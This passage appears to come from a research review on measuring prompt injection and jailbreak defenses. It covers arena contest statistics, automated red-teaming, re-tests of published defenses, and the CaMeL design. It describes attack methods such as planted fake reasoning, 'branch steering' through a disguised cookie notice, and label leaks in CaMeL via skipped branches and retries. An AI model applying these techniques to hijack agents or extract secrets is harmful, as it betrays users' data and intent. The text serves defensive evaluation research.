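### Success per attempt and persistent attackers

Suppose each attempt to break a defense succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

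P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts are independent, a defense with an ASR of 0.5% per attempt fails against about 63% of attackers who try 200 times.

The two measures can also rank defenses in opposite orders. Imagine that attackers make 200 attempts on each of 100 scenarios:

| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.5% in every scenario | 20% in 10 scenarios, 0% in the other 90 |
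| ASR per attempt | 0.5% | 2% |
| Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | About 63 | 10 |

Defense A looks four times as good when measured per attempt, but six times as bad against a persistent attacker. As with MELON, which figure matters depends on whether a service can cut attackers off after a few failures.

As with bounty queries, real attempts are not independent. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results that Anthropic published for a Gray Swan benchmark. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts worked 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 15 would have worked 38% of the time. The 15 real attempts were about as likely to produce a success as seven independent ones. This is probably partly because some scenarios are much harder than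 others.

The 13-model contest shows the same unevenness. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario, and 0.5% worked. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and equally popular, participants would have broken about 30 of the 37, but they broke 13. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts worked, and participants broke all 37 scenarios. Attempts on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often as attempts on Claude, but they broke less than three times as many scenarios.

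A ranking of models based on one attack attempt can show differences that disappear with more attempts. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with 4,700 strong attacks from a Gray Swan contest held in spring 2025. With one attack per target behavior, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviors. With ten attacks, most models did so on close to 100%.

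The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, gives both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Reflection AI hired Gray Swan to test its Beam model with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. In four areas, including cyberattacks and prompt injection, attempts rarely worked, but Shade still found a successful attack in most scenarios. It succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios on biological and chemical weapons. Reflection AI warns against using the prompt injection results to compare models, because Gray Swan trained the attacker for those tests against Claude models.

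The number of turns can also change how models rank, as Conley and Chang (2026) at Cisco found in *Proprietary Problems* when they tested the same models with single messages and with longer conversations. The 13-model contest allowed only one injection, so its ranking may not hold for attackers who can respond to what the agent does.

### What counts as a success

The published attack success rate also depends on which attempts organizers count. In the 13-model contest, participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted.

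The requirement that the agent hide the attack changed the figures even more. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met the other criteria in 23.7% of such cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. On harmful actions alone, Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Claude, compared with 17 times on the published rates. Concealment matters when the user could otherwise notice and undo the damage, but not when the agent has already sent a password to the attacker.

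Luck also affects the results. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once during the contest, and when they reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat success rate was at least 50%. One success in 300 attempts counts as breaking a model in that scenario, whether the attack works every time or almost never. Rerunning each successful attack ten times would distinguish reliable attacks from lucky ones and add relatively few runs, because there are far fewer successes than attempts.

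The mix of participants also affects the ASR. If 100 experts make 100 attempts each and succeed 5% of the time, the ASR is 5%. If 400 beginners then join, make 100 attempts each and succeed 0.5% of the time, the ASR falls to 1.4%, even though the model is the same and attackers have found more breaks. Dziemian and colleagues report that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results.

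### Recurring rounds

Gray Swan held its first contest in September and October 2024. According to Gray Swan, it then launched the arena as a lasting way to test new models. Alongside prize contests, the company's *Proving Ground* sets new challenges every Wednesday. The three contests with the fullest public figures were very different in size:

| Contest | Models | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per model | Prizes |
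|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contest, September–October 2024 | 25 | 631 | 100,000 | 4,000 | $40,000 |
| Agent challenge, March–April 2025 | 22 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 82,000 | $171,800 |
| Prompt injection contest, published March 2026 | 13 | 464 | 272,000 | 21,000 | $40,000 |

The agent challenge had 44 scenarios, with new ones each week for four weeks. Participants could attack by chatting with an agent or by planting text in data it read. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and chatting in 5.7%. An automated judge ruled first, and experts from the UK and US government AI institutes heard appeals. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules on every target behavior.

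The prompt injection contest has since become a series, and the Beam report lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the arena reopened in October with a $300,000 prize pool. Reflection also describes a three-week contest, co-sponsored with other AI companies, in which participants attack agents in the software that customers use. This contest should give better evidence about deployed systems than earlier rounds, which tested models with their outside filters off.

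The case for repeating contests is that fixed tests stop being informative. Reflection ran one standard injection template on several open-weight models from 2026. It never worked on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3 in 949 AgentDojo-style episodes each, and it worked 3.1% of the time on Beam. A short instruction to ignore commands in tool outputs cut Beam's rate to 0.3%. Those rates would look excellent in a defense paper, but Shade could still find successful attacks on Beam in most scenarios. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the 13-model contest. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* similarly argues that competitions show what dedicated attackers can find against models that already resist known attacks.

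### Whether models are getting harder to break

The clearest sign of progress is that the same attacks worked less often on a developer's newer model. Of the 2,679 attacks saved from the prompt injection contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, at about the time of the contest, so it is unlikely to have trained the model on these attacks. The comparison is biased toward the newer model because some of the attacks were written for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these made up at most 14% of the set.

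Replaying saved attacks is still a static evaluation, and it tends to overstate the security of robust models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks developed on easy targets seldom work on hard ones. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Most of the saved attacks came from easy targets, and only 2.5% of the full set worked on Opus 4.5, although people who attacked it directly had broken it in 35% of scenarios. A new model could resist most old attacks and still be broken by people who study it for a week.

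Developers also train models on known attacks. One common technique plants fake reasoning in the text an agent reads, so that the model treats the attacker's argument as its own. It had the highest success rate of any technique in the prompt injection contest, at 4.3%. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, discovered a version that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. It works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has trained every release since GPT-5.3 on GPT-Red's attacks. The company reports that, on its hardest test of injections placed directly in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol fails a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

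Anthropic's published results on Gray Swan's benchmark show almost no change between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with at least one of 15 attempts working 20.8% of the time on the first and 20.0% on the second. The comparisons cover different attacks and possibly different starting models, so both may be accurate. But training on GPT-Red's attacks, like any repair fitted to one attacker, may help less against others, and independent rounds can test whether it does. On the same benchmark, the rate was 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 5.9% for Sonnet 5 and 2.6% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is reporting on itself and its competitors, and its figures would be more convincing if Gray Swan or a government institute published the same comparison.

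Automated attackers may also be overtaking human red-teamers. OpenAI rebuilt the arena's prompt injection scenarios and ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, while human red-teamers broke 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. But in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran a year earlier, people collectively broke every scenario and beat the automated search. The results are hard to reconcile without knowing how many attempts the people in OpenAI's comparison made. If GPT-Red is as strong as it appears, a low success rate in an arena may partly reflect how little time people spent on each scenario.

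### Separating better defenses from different contests

Comparing the headline results of successive rounds is unreliable. Participants in the 2025 agent challenge broke every model on every target behavior, while participants in the next big contest broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. The agent challenge, however, drew about 1,900 attempts for each pairing of model and scenario, nearly six times as many as Opus 4.5 received. It also allowed longer conversations and did not require the agent to hide anything from the user.

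Organizers could separate these effects by entering an old model in every round as an anchor. Suppose a developer's model has an ASR of 2% in spring and its successor has 1.5% in autumn. If the old model's ASR in autumn is 4%, attackers have improved, and attacks succeed less than half as often on the successor. If it is 1%, the autumn tasks were harder, and the successor is less robust than the old model. Companies retire old models, so an open-weight model would be the most practical anchor. Keeping some scenarios secret and reusing them in later rounds would also help. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the 2025 and 2026 rounds that uses either method.

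Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that successful attacks in the rounds accumulated at a roughly constant rate with no sign of a plateau, and concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. However, the count excludes only exact duplicates. One participant's family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A constant rate could mean that attackers kept discovering new weaknesses or that they kept reusing one. The number of newly broken scenarios per thousand attempts would show which.

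### Who enters and who sees the data

Arenas could test many academic defenses side by side, but they rarely do. Of the 13 models in the prompt injection contest, only Meta's SecAlign-70B came from a line of published defenses. It was easier to break than the Claude and GPT models. That result is weak evidence about the defense, because the organizers did not enter the undefended Llama model it was built on. The organizers also asked companies to switch off their filters, which excluded that class of defenses.

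Sponsors also influence which models are tested. The UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for the 2025 agent challenge, according to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, and the targets included unreleased models. Anthropic proposed the prompt injection contest, and attacks on its three models had some of the lowest success rates. Random model names and automatic checks of the agent's actions make deliberate favoritism difficult, and sponsors' competitors entered too. But the choice of scenarios can favor a developer whose training resembles them. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that attacks succeeded less often on coding tasks because those tasks used real transcripts similar to the models' safety training.

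Gray Swan also has a commercial interest. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan serves OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, and uses arena data to train Shade and a filter that it sells. Co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These ties give the arena access to models that outsiders can't reach, but Gray Swan earns money from the companies it ranks.

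Most of the attack data is private. Gray Swan published the scenarios and judging software from the prompt injection contest, along with 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that did not work on any closed model. The UK and US institutes received everything. Participating companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them. As with private attack programs, the secrecy limits misuse but leaves academic teams with little data for training or testing defenses, while large developers have thousands of examples. Microsoft and the SaTML organizers published their data, which was easier to justify because the targets were weaker models and the attackers' goals were harmless.

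A conference could run an arena for the defenses it accepts. Prizes came to about $7,800 per model in the agent challenge and about $3,100 in the prompt injection contest, excluding staff and computing. Attackers' time is a tighter constraint than money. Spread over 100 defenses instead of 13 models, the 272,000 attempts in the prompt injection contest would have come to about 2,700 per defense, or 73 per scenario. A weakness that attackers can exploit in 0.5% of attempts would then have only a 31% chance of showing up in a given scenario. On several models in the contest, successes began to climb steeply only after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a technique that others could reuse. A conference arena would therefore do better to test 15 defenses thoroughly than 100 briefly. It could choose the 15 by lottery, enter each alongside its undefended model, and pay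 more for breaking the defenses that few people manage to break.

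## Narrower problems and narrower claims

Outside attackers, bounties and contests can test a claim only if it is clear enough for someone to refute. Some researchers think many claims about language model safety are too vague to refute, and that better procedure won't help until the field studies narrower problems.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Carlini and Tramèr, make this case in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, first posted in 2025 and published in the ICML 2026 proceedings. They compare language models with image classifiers, where the attacker had a precise task, such as causing a wrong label while changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale.

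### Why the problems are hard to pin down

The argument for narrower problems starts with the lack of a formal definition of "harmful". Researchers usually let a second language model decide which answers are harmful, so its verdicts become the definition. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge miss the same answers. Using human judges helps only partly, since most people can't tell whether bomb instructions would work.

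The attack space for jailbreaks also has no natural limit. In image classification, an attacker who alters a picture of a cat has to leave the cat recognizable, because if the picture now shows a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right. The limit on pixel changes is a rough way to enforce this. A jailbreak has no original to resemble, because the model should never give the harmful answer. Attackers can write anything, and under some threat models they can also fine-tune the model. There is no agreed rule for excluding trivial attacks, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has supplied.

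A program has little to optimize without a formal goal or a limit. Gradient attacks on language models have to aim for a substitute, such as an answer that begins by agreeing to help, and Rando and colleagues consider them close to random search. This part of the argument has weakened since 2025. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker GPT-Red beats human red-teamers, and agents can now improve published attack algorithms.

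Finally, companies update closed models without notice. If an attack works in March and fails in June, outsiders can't tell whether a defense stopped it or the model changed.

Together, these problems make a weak claim hard to refute. Suppose a paper reports that 2% of jailbreaks succeed against its defense, and an outsider later reports 60%. The defense's designers can reply that the answers weren't harmful, that the attack was out of scope, or that the model has changed. The same dispute would arise with a held-out team or a bounty unless someone had settled those points in advance.

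The argument applies less well to prompt injection. Rando and colleagues list defining success as a problem for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but they acknowledge that the goal of an injection is often clear and that researchers can directly measure whether it was achieved.

### Two reasons to write a paper

Rando and colleagues propose that each paper state which of two purposes it serves, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. One purpose is to expose a real vulnerability, and an attack on a vaguely defined target can do this usefully if the potential harm is clear and immediate. The other is to advance scientific understanding, for which they recommend formal, well-defined problems that researchers can study rigorously. They argue that if the field can't make progress on those problems, it has little hope with broader ones.

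The proposal is less clear about defenses for real products. Its example of useful real-world work is an attack, and a paper that defends a product would still need to state the harm and the attacker precisely.

Schwinn and colleagues make more concrete proposals. They want researchers to study single, measurable harms, test on open models and share benchmarks. Later work from Munich, where Schwinn is based, illustrates this approach.

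*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint for which Schwinn is the contact author, reports that automated judges did only slightly better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. This is much worse than the accuracy Mu found, partly because the set contained only answers that another judge had already called harmful, which left out the easy refusals. People agreed with that earlier judge in only 1,437 of 6,642 cases, or 22% (the preprint appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). If the same share held elsewhere, a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 50% would really be 11%.

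The team's remedy is ReliableBench, a set of harmful requests that judges score more consistently. Choosing requests that are easier to judge narrows what the benchmark covers. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, as the team suggests, the benchmark will probably contain fewer requests for such propaganda. The human labels also measured whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful.

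Shared software is the other part of the plan. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) packages 12 attacks and 13 judges for open-weight models. Its developers fixed errors in existing tools, mostly in how they split text into tokens, which raised the ASR of the same attack on the same model by up to 28%. Two papers could therefore disagree about a defense because of a software bug. But the developers acknowledge that few researchers have adopted earlier toolkits, and theirs doesn't yet directly support defenses added outside the model.

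### Re-evaluations since 2025

Schwinn and colleagues predicted that outsiders would re-test language model defenses less often than they had re-tested image defenses. The evidence since then is mixed. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a team led by Zhan got past eight prompt injection defenses in 2025, each with an attack success rate above 50%. Adding JBShield, HiddenDetect, SecAlign and known-answer detection brings the total to at most 24 in less than two years. The corresponding figure for image defenses was more than 50, from studies published over three years.

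The pace is not obviously slower, though both counts are rough and some of the 24 may be duplicates. The share of defenses that anyone re-tests matters more, but nobody seems to have counted how many language model defenses exist. Schwinn and colleagues also promised a retrospective that could have included such a count, but it does not seem to have appeared.

The prediction rests on testing language models being expensive, which fits who has done the work. Nasr and colleagues come mostly from large AI companies. Several other re-evaluations come from teams proposing a replacement, who have a motive to attack the old defense harder than their own. Researchers also return to the same defenses. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) re-tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, all of which Nasr and colleagues had already broken, and found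 that defenses with a low attack success rate on fixed attacks reached up to 50% under adaptive ones.

Re-testing can take little work when a paper makes a precise claim and releases its models. Derya and Sunar describe how Schwinn and Geisler re-tested Circuit Breakers. They took an attack from the original evaluation that alters the numbers representing the input inside the model, and made three changes to it. The modified attack succeeded every time on both released models.

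### Reviewers and modest claims

Authors who narrow their claims may find it harder to get through peer review. In his 2020 essay, Carlini wrote that a defense seemed to be accepted only if its authors claimed that it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He knew of good papers with more restricted threat models that conferences never accepted. This is one experienced researcher's impression, but if he is right, asking authors for modest claims will achieve little until reviewers reward such claims.

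Carlini also argued that authors may narrow a claim by restricting the threat model, but that "the defender doesn't get to choose the attack that is used."

*RAISED* (2026), a training method meant to make agents resist prompt injection, is a borderline case. Its developers claim robustness only against injections written without reference to the defended model. They also tried an adaptive attack, but it got no signal to learn from, and they did not present its failure as evidence of robustness. The paper is more candid than most defense papers, but it leaves open whether the method resists adaptive attacks.

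The claim still restricts the kind of attack more than the attacker's capabilities. A realistic threat model might deny the attacker any access to the defended model, but the attacker could still optimize injections on a similar open model and plant the best ones. A test under that threat model would have to include those injections as well as the templates from public benchmarks.

This loophole also affects how to measure the reform, because a claim can survive by covering very little. StruQ's resistance to known hand-written injections has held up, but that is little help to users when optimized injections get through. A higher survival rate from narrower claims would benefit readers only if the surviving claims still covered attacks they care about.

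### A scoped claim: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes a claim that is narrow and still useful. It builds on Willison's idea of giving an agent two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
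2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from untrusted text, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model can return a value but can't give the planner instructions.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to the address in Bob's latest email, and the email contains an injection. The injected text can't make the agent delete files, because the program has no such step. But it might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the notes would then go to the attacker unless a policy blocked the call.

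Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, use "control flow integrity" to mean that the plan alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Protecting the values inside the plan is a separate problem.

| What an attacker might try | Does CaMeL's design cover it? |
|---|---|
| Use injected text to add an action to the plan | Yes, whatever the text says |
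| Use injected text to change a value, such as an address | Only if a policy covers that tool call |
| Enter a malicious request as the user | No, CaMeL trusts the user |
| Get injected text repeated in the answer the user reads | No |
| Infer a secret from the program's timing or errors | Not reliably |

The last three rows draw on *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), which proposes additions for each gap. Tallam and Miller work at a security company. They report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks, but that figure is second-hand, and their reference for CaMeL points to a different paper.

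Later work has tested how far the claim holds. Foerster and colleagues adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 conditional branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

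Foerster and colleagues also found an attack, which they call branch steering, that works without breaking the plan. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the plan's own step for dismissing cookie notices then clicks on it. They tested the attack without CaMeL's policies, which are hard to write for clicks because a click has no fixed meaning. The guarantee on control flow held, but it protected the user less than it would in a system with clearly defined tools.

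Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways for information to leak past CaMeL's labels. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret, but not when the program skips the branch, even though the lack of a change also reveals something. A program with two such branches can send an email only when an account balance exceeds some threshold, and no label will show that the email depends on the balance. The other leak comes from the loop that retries a failed program. CaMeL doesn't track whether a policy blocked each attempt, and over many attempts this yes-or-no signal can reveal an entire secret.

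Injected text can't write the planner's program, so exploiting either leak would seem to require a planner that happened to write leaky code, or an attacker who had reached the user's own request. Garby and colleagues are also promoting a rival system, which has machine-checked proofs, while CaMeL has no comparable proof. They report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. Their own system still let through two of 1,296 attacks, presumably because a proof covers only the property it states.

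No published attack seems to have overturned CaMeL's guarantee on control flow. Critics have instead identified exactly what the guarantee does not cover, which is hard to do for a defense that claims only to reduce harmful behavior. CaMeL has also been attacked less than most defenses, since Nasr and colleagues did not test it.

Narrow checks can work on a smaller scale too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to test nine setups meant to keep secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in application code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is evidence that the check keeps those secrets out of the model's answers, but it is little evidence about other harms.

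### Replies to the argument

Rando and colleagues report several objections to their own position, including that narrow problems are toy problems. Researchers could study jailbreaks of a fixed length, for example, but real attackers would ignore the limit. Limits on pixel changes were a known simplification, and some researchers see the move to unlimited attackers as progress toward real security.

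Testing on a narrow problem can still rule out a defense. If a real attacker can use every attack the narrow problem allows, the worst-case ASR is at least as high in the real setting as in the narrow one. A defense that fails on the narrow problem therefore also fails on the real one, but passing is much weaker evidence that a defense works.

Another objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that attackers can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which again makes it hard to say what the model must never produce.

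Companies might also reduce harm enough by layering filters, monitoring and secrecy, even without a clean guarantee. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but worry that complicated, opaque systems prevent rigorous testing. How much layering helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 5% do when the second filter misses half of what the first one misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats this overlap as something to measure, and attacks each filter with a search that targets the quantity the filter computes. A company that published such measurements would be making a scoped claim about a layered system, so layering and scoped claims are compatible.

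Others say that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement in the worst case. The arena results fit that distinction, since each attempt is less likely to succeed against newer models, but persistent attackers still break many scenarios.

### What happened with bounded image changes

Image classifiers are the best test of whether narrowing produces defenses that last, because researchers agreed on a limit years ago. The limit also made the most durable defense possible. Adversarial training looks for model weights θ that achieve

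minimum over θ of the average over images x of [ maximum over changes δ of size at most ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label, ε is the limit on δ, such as 8/255, and the loss measures how wrong the classifier is. During training, a gradient attack approximates the inner maximum for each image. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the image with a different one, making the maximum meaningless.

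Most of the image defenses that failed in the 2018 and 2020 studies made claims precise enough to attack, so vagueness can't explain why they were wrong. Weak evaluation explains it better, which supports the procedural reforms. The shared limit on perturbation size did make the failures easy to demonstrate and a standard test like AutoAttack possible.

Adversarial training and its variants did last, but under attack, even the leading models that Yao and colleagues tested misclassified about four images in ten. Rando and colleagues describe even this limited problem as still unsolved after a decade of research. Some image defenses come with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer. If the proof is correct, no attack can refute it, but it doesn't cover changes beyond the limit.

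Narrowing produced claims that readers could trust, but only about one family of defenses, which performed modestly. CaMeL doesn't need an equivalent of ε for text, because its guarantee on control flow holds whatever the injected text says. The guarantee dates only from 2025, so attackers have had far less time to test it than to test adversarial training.
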